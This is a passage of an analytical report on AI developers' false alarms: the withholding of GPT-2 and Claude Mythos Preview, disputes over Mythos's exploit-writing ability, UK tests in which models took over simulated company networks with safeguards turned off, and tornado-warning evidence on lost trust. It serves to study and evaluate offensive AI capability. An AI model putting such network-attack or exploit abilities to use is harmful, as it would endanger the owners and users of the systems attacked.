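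The claim that staff stop paying attention rests mainly on an analogy with hospitals, where there is good evidence of the problem. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days. Of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms they examined in detail, about 89% were false. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) observed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly after a run of alarms that had needed no action.

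The analogy doesn't fit an automatic filter very well, because the filter blocks a request without waiting for anyone to respond. It fits better where a person has to decide what to do about an alert, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026 when they let the ExploitGym test continue. But that case isn't good evidence of fatigue, because the alert wasn't ignored. Responders traced it to its source, and the staff then gave the wrong advice. A company could test for fatigue directly by inserting realistic simulated alerts and checking whether staff respond more slowly after a week with many false alarms.

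### Trusted access

Better filters can reduce false alarms only if harmful and harmless requests look different. A penetration tester and a criminal may type exactly the same words, but they differ in who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed. A filter can't reliably detect these differences from the conversation alone. Anthropic's verification programs therefore check the user instead of the request.

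Exemptions can help a great deal where false alarms are concentrated. In the invented example, if 90% of the biologists' requests came from people with an exemption, the biologists' false alarms would fall from 250 to 25 per million requests of all kinds. The total would fall from 500 to 275, without weakening the filter for the general public.

The remedy reaches people slowly and unevenly. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only certain US organizations could use it, and the company was still working with the US government to extend access abroad. A virologist in another country, or anyone still waiting for approval, had to use an Opus model instead.

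Vetting can also miss dangerous users. An approved user keeps access to abilities the filter would otherwise block, so one dishonest scientist or stolen account could do more harm than one request that slips past a filter. Professional credentials don't prove good intentions. In September, for example, Anthropic blocked scientists, some of them in state-backed research groups, over possible weapons work. Anthropic limits the damage by lifting only the relevant filters, so a biologist with access to Mythos still can't use it to attack computer networks. It also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, which gives it a chance to discover a mistake and withdraw the exemption.

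## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, two models withheld as too dangerous

A filter leaves most people with a usable model, but a developer that doesn't trust its filters can keep the model from the public altogether. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both companies said they feared misuse, and each released the same model or a successor within months. Critics accused both of raising a false alarm to get attention.

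### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. It could write coherent paragraphs of unusual quality for the time. OpenAI worried in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people would use such models to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company published a version with 117 million parameters and held back the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

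François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, called OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. VentureBeat also said that outsiders could not fully verify the results. The EFF, a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, several outside researchers replicated the work in whole or in part, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. By November other groups had published even larger language models, so the last few weeks of withholding can't have prevented much. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

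In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while acknowledging that it could not know of every threat. Until then the public had only had smaller versions of GPT-2, but the one released in August was nearly as good as the full model. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from both, and the August version scored 6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91 for the full model. Anyone who wanted to flood the internet with fake news had therefore had a close substitute since August. Given that OpenAI had still seen no strong evidence of misuse, the alarm over GPT-2 was probably false, at least for the near future. It also did little harm, since researchers waited less than nine months for a model that some of them could rebuild themselves.

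### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model was too good at hacking. Hacking involves finding flaws in software, called vulnerabilities, and writing exploits, which turn those flaws into working attacks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

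The exploits worried Anthropic most. Writing for the company in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into components of an attack and combine those components into a complete attack. This ability was one of the main reasons Anthropic limited access to the model.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners were to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers had a similarly capable model.

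OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to find out whether it was dangerous, whereas Anthropic already believed that Mythos Preview was dangerous and delayed it to reduce the damage that such a model could do. In the release rule, fixing software flaws lowers M, the cost of a miss, but leaves P, the chance of danger, unchanged. M may not fall in proportion to the number of flaws fixed, because fixing half of them will not much hinder an attacker who needs only one way into a network.

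Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released the successors, Mythos 5 for approved organizations and the filtered Fable 5 for everyone else.

### The critics

The AI Now Institute's *‘Safety first’ puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* reproduces remarks by Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. She noted that Anthropic's April announcement did not compare Mythos Preview with existing automated security tools or give any false-positive rates. Without those rates, readers can't judge the tool's accuracy, since a tool that flags every line of code will "find" every flaw. And if older tools could find the same flaws, withholding Mythos Preview protects nobody. Khlaaf added that restricting access to the model kept independent experts from checking the claims.

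Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, tried to make the missing comparison in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He isolated the relevant code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words), spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully worked out the subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

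The security expert Bruce Schneier cited Fort's result and called the announcement "very much a PR play". But in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) also thought the people panicking were right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the timing. By this account, the danger was real but came from AI models in general, and Anthropic had drawn too much attention to its own. In April, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credited Anthropic with some admirable restraint, though he suspected the danger was smaller than the company claimed. By June, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he had decided it was all a routine of "scare, hype, release". He noted that several people who had signed the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei, now ran Anthropic.

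Some of this criticism rested on less evidence than it seemed to. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport listed Fort's test and a similar one from the chief executive of Hugging Face. A reader replied that the chief executive had only been quoting Fort, so both items referred to the same test.

Others thought Anthropic was right. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

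### Recognizing a flaw and finding one

Fort's models had an easier task than Mythos Preview. They received the faulty function by itself, with some explanation and, for the OpenBSD flaw, a hint about what to consider. Mythos Preview started with a whole program and an instruction that amounted to "find a flaw".

The false positives were a bigger problem. Two days after the announcement, a reader gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models three times on each version. They caught the real flaw in all 18 runs, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. If one function in a thousand had a serious flaw, a tool with these error rates would produce about 666 false reports for each real one. The true figure would probably be lower, because repaired code looks much more like faulty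 code than ordinary code does, but a tool this prone to false alarms would still waste a lot of its users' time.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, describes a harder test run by the security company Semgrep. Semgrep gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tools and the files that contained the two flaws, and told them to find vulnerabilities. None of them identified either flaw. The models mostly failed even when Semgrep named the function to look at.

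Fort replied with a program that uses cheap models to scan entire codebases. In *System Over Model*, Fort says it needed no hints and found real flaws, including the one in FreeBSD. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outsider, clearbluejar, tried the program on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that conclusion. The essay notes that Fort did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw this way. So cheap models with good supporting software can probably find straightforward flaws in large programs, but nobody in this exchange showed that they could find subtle ones.

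None of these tests measured the ability that most worried Anthropic, which was building and running exploits. Fort asked the models only how someone might exploit the flaws, and acknowledged that a model like Mythos might be clearly ahead of the others at actually doing it. ExploitBench does measure this ability, using 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Mythos Preview took full control in 16 to 18 cases, and OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 did so in one or two.

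Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws that 21 large organizations published was 262% above their 2025 average, but they may have been searching harder, with up to $100 million of free model use.

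Results varied widely between projects. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos Preview, but only one described a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find.

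Anthropic eventually supplied one of the numbers that Khlaaf had asked for. Its May update on *Project Glasswing* reported that reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms it had engaged, had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real. This is the share of reports that were correct, so it does not measure how many flaws the model missed. The reviewers agreed that a flaw was high or critical in only 62.4% of cases. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looked at flaws that had been rated by both Claude and the developers who maintain the software, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

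On this evidence, Anthropic was right that the model was a large advance in writing exploits. Anthropic has not shown that the model was a comparable advance in finding flaws, and it overstated how serious many of the flaws were.

### The UK's network tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April. The institute uses simulated company networks, where an attacker must carry out a long series of steps rather than exploit a single flaw. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the first network, called "The Last Ones". It has since tested much stronger models on a harder network.

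| Time in 2026 | Model | Network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, weakly defended, 32 steps | 3 of 10 attempts |
| By June | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy, hardened, with no planted way in | Every completed run |

No earlier model had completed The Last Ones. Mythos Preview got through 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, the next best, got through 16. But the simulated company had no staff or software trying to stop the attack, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and left open whether it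 could attack well-defended ones.

In December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over the hardened network without help, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168. They too faced no active defenders, and the institute had turned off their safeguards. A setup error also gave them more initial access than intended.

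These results support one part of Anthropic's warning, that other developers would soon have models with similar abilities. By December both Astra models were on the market, with safeguards, and both could do far more to a simulated network than Mythos Preview had done in April. Defenders therefore had a head start of only a few months.

### How defenders used the time

By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about so few repairs and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, though the public data could not support so firm a conclusion.

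Anthropic's more ordinary explanation was that open-source maintainers are often volunteers and were already receiving many poor AI-generated reports. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code, as Mozilla did, could move much faster.

The share of fixed flaws did not improve over the next five months. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of every severity, found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and projects had fixed 629 of them, or 12%, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The count may omit some fixes, and the published data have had errors. In September, Garrity found that the dashboard listed 421 fixes while Anthropic's more detailed ledger listed 202.

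So when Fable 5 came out in June, most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were probably still unfixed. The nine weeks helped large companies with security staff but did much less for the volunteer projects that many of them depend on. Anthropic was relying mainly on Fable 5's filters, not on repaired software, to prevent attacks.

### Attacks in 2026

There was no sign of a disaster in the first half of 2026. Garrity's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* counted 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them. That rate, 1.3%, is about the same as for flaws in general, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reported that Project Glasswing had led to 126 published flaws and one confirmed attack, when the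 usual rate would give one or two. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, found that attackers who used AI were mostly improving on existing methods.

These counts are a poor test of Anthropic's warning because they cover flaws that defenders found and announced. Anthropic was worried about flaws that attackers would find first and keep secret. Joos also reported a figure that fits the warning better: the typical time between the announcement of a flaw and the first confirmed attack had fallen from 120 days to 80. If AI helps attackers write exploits, this delay should shrink, though it could shrink for other reasons too.

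Attacks then rose sharply in the autumn. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was roughly eight times that of the spring, when the regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month. Many, but not all, of these breaches are thought to involve AI. In December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

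Anthropic had predicted that attacks would become more frequent and more destructive, and they did become more frequent. But the British agency described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent, not novel, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. They don't sound like a wave of attacks through unknown flaws, which had seemed to be the most immediate danger from Mythos Preview.

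The attackers combined automated software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Anthropic's restriction could not have stopped anyone from using an open model. It may have kept attackers from having a better model in the spring, but the autumn figures can't show whether it did.

### When a successful precaution looks like a false alarm

Marcus observed in June that the world had not ended. That would be expected if Mythos Preview had never been dangerous, but also if it had been dangerous and the restriction had worked, so it doesn't show whether the restriction was necessary.

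A hypothetical example shows how little a quiet period reveals. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and anyone can use it, it has a 60% chance of causing an obvious disaster within six months. If it is dangerous but the developer withholds it, the chance is 5%. A safe model never causes one.

| Developer's decision | Chance of danger at the start | Chance of danger after six quiet months |
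|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 50% | 29% |
| Withhold | 50% | 49% |

If the developer releases the model and no harm follows, that is good evidence the model was safe, but the same outcome after withholding it is little evidence either way. Critics who overlook this difference will conclude that nearly every successful precaution was a false alarm. But the developer can't claim that withholding the model prevented harm either, since no harm would have followed a pointless restriction.

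Comparable public models offer a partial way around this problem. Skeptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests and whose release caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The version Anthropic's partners received was much better at writing exploits. GPT-5.5's uneventful release therefore offers more reassurance about models at its level than about a model several months ahead of it.

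OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, so it could see how people used each size before releasing a slightly stronger one. Anthropic couldn't easily do the same with Claude Mythos Preview, because the model's exploits might cause serious damage at the first stage, but it did release the filtered version before widening access to the unfiltered one.

### Lost sales and free publicity

Marcus and Schneier both suspected a commercial motive. Withholding a model gives up revenue, because the developer has paid to train it and then turns most customers away. Anthropic also gave away up to $100 million of use at its own prices, though the computing power presumably cost it less. But it got worldwide press coverage for having a model too powerful to sell, and some of the largest companies in the world tried the model. Once the free credits ran out, those companies would pay $25 per million tokens of input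 and $125 per million tokens of output.

Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the announcement. Investors may have been responding to the warning, or to evidence that the company had built the best model for programming, which customers would want whether or not it was dangerous. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced that it was also keeping a model from the general public. Schneier presumed that OpenAI wanted some of the attention, but a company that had built an equally dangerous model would have made the same announcement.

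The critics have interests too. AISLE competes with Anthropic's security tools, and Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* has since advertised that AISLE matches Mythos at finding flaws. Schneier advises AISLE, according to the former penetration tester's essay. These interests don't make Fort's experiment wrong, and Fort published the unfavorable results on repaired code along with the favorable ones.

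A company's warning can be right even if the company profits from it. But a company with an ordinary model might gain just as much by calling it dangerous. If so, outsiders can't judge the claim from the announcement alone and need evidence that the company could not have produced if the claim were false. The exploit benchmarks are evidence of this kind, but most of them came out weeks after the announcement. The phrase "scare, hype, release" also leaves out that Anthropic was still withholding the unfiltered model from the public in June.

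### What to write down before the outcome is known

If a developer wants people to be able to check its alarm later, it has to commit itself in advance. It could start by publishing how the withheld model and the best public models perform on the same code with the same budget, including how often each reports a flaw that isn't there. This would have answered Khlaaf in April and shown whether the new model created the danger or public models already posed it.

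The developer could also forecast what will happen once anyone can use a model of that ability without safeguards. For example, it might predict that attacks through previously unknown flaws will double within six months of the release of the first open-weight model that fully exploits 15 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Another developer will probably publish such a model eventually, so the forecast could be tested even if the first company keeps withholding its own. A forecast about the withheld model would be useless, because nobody will see what attackers would have done with it. If defenders have fixed many flaws before the open-weight model comes out, investigators could compare projects that received Anthropic's reports with similar projects that didn't.

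Anthropic has made one such record, a ledger of flaws that it has reported or plans to report. For each flaw, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. Anthropic can therefore show that it already knew about a flaw when it published the hash, without helping attackers in the meantime. The ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Its dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash. Garrity found in September that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk.

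The ledger could also help settle the argument about cheaper models. As Anthropic reveals each flaw, testers can give the old code, without hints, to models that were public in April and see which find it. Semgrep did this for two flaws, and the ledger will eventually allow it for hundreds. Other people have already found some of the flaws on their own. Garrity counted 18 that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

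In April, Anthropic said that it needed to make progress on safeguards, but not how good they had to be before it would lift the restriction. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later. Its engineers may have made rapid progress, or the company may have lowered its standard because it wanted to start selling. Outsiders could have told which if Anthropic had stated in April how often testers could get past the filters before a release was unacceptable.

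## Tornado warnings and safety regulation as evidence on false alarms and trust

People who think GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview were false alarms may take the next warning from an AI company less seriously, even if it is true. If this cry-wolf effect is strong, counting only lost sales and delayed research understates the harm of a false alarm. Much of the field evidence on the effect comes from tornado warnings in the United States. About three in four of these warnings are false, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period, so residents have experienced many false alarms.

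### How people respond to tornado warnings

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that are false alarms. Using casualty data from 1986 onwards, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, after allowing for how frequent and intense the tornadoes were and how much notice people had. They didn't observe whether people ignored warnings, so some other difference between the places could explain the result.

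Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, tested whether people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. They telephoned 804 people soon after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, most of them real tornadoes, and asked what each person had done. They compared the answers with the county's false-alarm ratio over about three years. Where the ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action (the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting) were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

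Trainor and colleagues urged caution about this result, with good reason. They interviewed 804 people but in only 17 counties, so they had at most 17 different false-alarm ratios to compare. If people in a few high-ratio counties were casual about warnings for some other reason, the data would look the same. Also, only 11% of the households they tried to interview took part.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such loss of response. They surveyed 4,162 people online in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and matched them to their counties' false-alarm ratios over five years. Where the ratio was 10 points higher, the odds of acting were 3% to 6% higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margins of error rule out an 18% fall, so the disagreement with Trainor and colleagues is probably not just chance.

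Lim and colleagues also asked people how a false alarm would affect them. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% agreed that they would second-guess them. People reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. But these are self-reports, and people may behave differently when they hear sirens several times in a month.

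### Why the surveys disagree

Residents in both surveys had little idea how often warnings were false. Nearly two-thirds of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. In the southeastern survey, people guessed on average that 39% of warnings were false, but the true figure was 87% to 88%. Their guesses did not correlate with their own county's record.

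In the first survey, the actual false alarm ratio predicted people's behavior, but their perception of the ratio did not. In the second survey, the actual ratio made no difference, and people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act. This may be because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions. The first survey's result is harder to explain, because people would have to be reacting to a record they can't describe. They may have picked up habits from experience without counting false alarms, or the 17 counties may have differed in other ways.

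Forecasters and residents also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado strikes just outside the warned area, the warning is officially false, but a resident who sees damage nearby may still be glad of the warning. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning with no justification, ranging from an honest mistake to a lie, and 7% thought of siren tests and malfunctions. The official false alarm ratio counts near misses and groundless warnings equally, though they probably have very different effects on trust.

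The counties' false alarm ratios are also noisy, because the average county in the southeastern survey had fewer than 13 warnings in five years. If every warning had an 87% chance of being false, about one in five counties with 12 warnings would have a ratio of 100% by chance. Nearly a third of the respondents lived in counties with that ratio. Such noise tends to make a real effect harder to detect, so Lim and colleagues could have missed a small one.

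Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker intention to respond to warnings. A forecaster who issues fewer warnings to protect the service's reputation could therefore damage it by missing more tornadoes.

### Raising the threshold or stating the probability

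An experiment can vary false alarms while holding everything else constant. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had nearly 400 students each play the manager of a road maintenance company and decide on each of 60 nights whether to salt the roads. Most of the students had a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

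Different groups received advice with different thresholds, and some students also saw the probability of freezing. The last two columns show how much more often decisions matched the advice among students who saw it than among students who didn't.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, of 18 | Effect of advice alone | Effect of advice with probability |
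|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | +5% | +6% |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | +11% | +20% |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | +10% | +23% |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | −1% | 0% |

Students followed the advice less when the threshold was 10% than when it was 20% or 30%, a modest cry-wolf effect. But they ignored the advice with the fewest false alarms, perhaps because it missed most of the freezing nights.

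Stating the probability worked better than raising the threshold. Among students who saw no probabilities, moving the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality. Adding the probability at the 20% threshold improved both compliance and decisions, lowering the average expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991, nearly halfway to the minimum possible $920. This is probably because someone who hears "30%" expects most such nights to stay above freezing, so a mild night doesn't make the forecast look wrong.

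### Adding credibility to the release rule

The basic release rule compares the harm from a miss, M, with the cost of a false alarm, A. Suppose that each false alarm also reduces the response to the next true alarm by a share c, and that a full response to that alarm would prevent harm of M. A false alarm then costs A + cM. With L still standing for M/A, a developer should release a model only if its chance of being dangerous satisfies

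P ≤ (1 + cL) / (1 + cL + L)

If c is zero, this is the original rule.

The survey by Trainor and colleagues suggests a rough value for c. Suppose 9 of a county's last 12 warnings were false and 60% of people respond. One more false alarm raises the share of false warnings from 75% to 77% and, by their estimate, lowers the response rate to about 59%, a relative drop of 1.5%. The results of Lim and colleagues imply that c is about zero. Both figures are for tornadoes, so the table also includes larger values.

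| Cut in the next response, c | Highest acceptable chance of danger at L = 100 | At L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 9.2% |

Even a small loss of credibility raises the trigger substantially when L is high. In the report's first worked example, a model with a clean test result had a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, which was too high for release at L = 100. But if each false alarm cuts the next response by 1.5%, the developer can release the model. Loss of credibility has much less effect on the decision after a strong alarm. The model that failed its test had a 30% chance of being dangerous, and the developer should still restrict it unless each false alarm cuts the next response by more than about 41%.

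Once c is more than a few percent, the size of the catastrophe hardly affects the limit. However large L becomes, the limit never falls below c/(1 + c), which is 4.8% when c is 5%. This is because the harm from a false alarm includes part of the loss from a future catastrophe, so it grows with L too. This partly answers the worry that an enormous imagined loss could justify restricting everything, but only if another true alarm with equally high stakes comes before people regain their trust. If the chance of that is only 50%, c should be halved.

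Misses also reduce credibility, and counting that loss brings the trigger back down somewhat. If a miss halved the next response, the limit at L = 100 and c = 5% would be 3.8% instead of 5.7%.

American forecasters tried raising their threshold for tornado warnings to reduce false alarms, after a survey found that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent. Between 2011 and 2015, the false-alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about fell from 75% to 58%. For every 100 tornadoes, that works out to roughly 68 fewer false alarms and 17 more misses.

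To make up for the extra misses, people would have had to become 29% more likely to respond to each warning. Trainor and colleagues' estimate implies that a three-point fall in the false alarm ratio would raise the response rate from 60% to only about 61%. The trade-off looks better if the missed tornadoes were mostly weak, as at least some were. Still, a warning system can easily lose more protection by missing dangers than it gains from greater trust.

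### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms in regulation

People soon learn whether a tornado came, but disputes over health and environmental rules can last for decades, which makes them more like disputes over AI. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged cases of regulating something harmless and judged only four to be genuine false alarms, although critics of precaution often claim that governments have a long record of such mistakes.

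Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* counts a case as a false alarm only if a government acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk wasn't there. About a third of the 88 cases that critics had called false alarms turned out to be real risks. Acid rain, for example, did damage some high-altitude forests. In another third, including the health effects of mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled. In most of the others, no government had acted, the critics had considered only one of several risks, or the precaution would have created a new danger.

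The four genuine cases were the planting of extra corn in 1971 to guard against a blight that did little damage, mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, cancer warnings on saccharin, and the slow approval of irradiated food in the United States.

The swine flu program did the most obvious harm. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix killed one, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It stopped after vaccinating about 40 million people, because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare neurological disease. The epidemic never came. The program, lawsuits and compensation cost roughly $224 million, while the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If the program could have prevented half of such a loss, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 11%. Officials had reasons to think the chance was higher, but they barely discussed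 stockpiling the vaccine until the danger was clearer. That would have let them vaccinate later, though distributing the vaccine might have taken too long.

Hansen and colleagues concluded that concern about false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution, but their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that they had counted highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. Some of the risks they counted as real could therefore be false alarms.

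It is also very hard to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Under a standard that strict, an unnecessary rule can stay in the undecided group forever. If every undecided case eventually proved harmless, the number of genuine false alarms would rise from four to about 33. Even 33 out of 88 wouldn't be a false-alarm rate for regulation, because the 88 cases came from critics' complaints, not from a sample of all precautionary rules.

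The requirement of government action also excludes some harmful alarms. Hansen and colleagues did not count the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism, because no government restricted the vaccine over it, even though vaccination rates in Britain fell. Under the same definition, the US export controls on Claude Fable 5 could count as a false alarm, but OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 could not, because a company made it.

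The study is most useful as a warning against relying on anecdotes. People who argue that precaution has a bad record often repeat the same examples, and most of the 88 examined were not clear mistakes.

### Applying the evidence to AI

A tornado warning protects people only if they believe it and take shelter, but an AI developer can withhold a model whether or not anyone else believes it is dangerous, so for that decision c may be close to zero. Credibility matters when the developer needs other people to act, such as software maintainers who have to fix the flaws it reports, staff who have to respond to alerts, and legislators who have to decide whether its warning justifies a law. A false alarm could leave the developer just as able to restrict its next model but less able to persuade a rival to do the same.

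AI alarms are also much rarer than tornado warnings, so each one makes up a larger share of the record. If a developer had raised one true alarm and one false one, another false alarm would raise its false-alarm ratio from 50% to 67%. If people reacted as Trainor and colleagues estimated, a 60% response would fall to 52%, a cut of about 14%, and at L = 100 the trigger would move to about 13%. This extrapolates a long way from a finding in 17 counties, but it shows why early alarms might matter more than later ones. An earlier experiment with the road-salting task is consistent with this. Students rated their trust in accurate forecasts at 2.86 out of 5 if they saw them first, but only 2.36 if they had already seen a run of inaccurate ones.

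Tornado forecasters keep an official count of false alarms, but it is less clear who would decide that an AI alarm was false. Even with tornadoes, residents' impressions of how often false alarms happen bear no relation to the official count. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer, whatever the county's record. Trust may therefore affect what people count as a false alarm, as well as being affected by false alarms. If the same is true of AI, people who already distrust a company will tend to remember its alarms as false, and a more accurate test will do little to change their minds.

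AI companies also have interests that the National Weather Service doesn't, including the publicity that critics accused OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some industries promote stories of false alarms to discredit regulation of their products. An AI company can have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate its product's danger so that the product seems powerful. Some residents called false tornado warnings lies even though the forecasters had nothing to sell, so an AI company should expect more suspicion.

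Researchers could measure c for AI directly. They could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of software maintainers or legislative staff about an earlier false alarm, show the whole group the same new warning, and compare how many in each half act on it.

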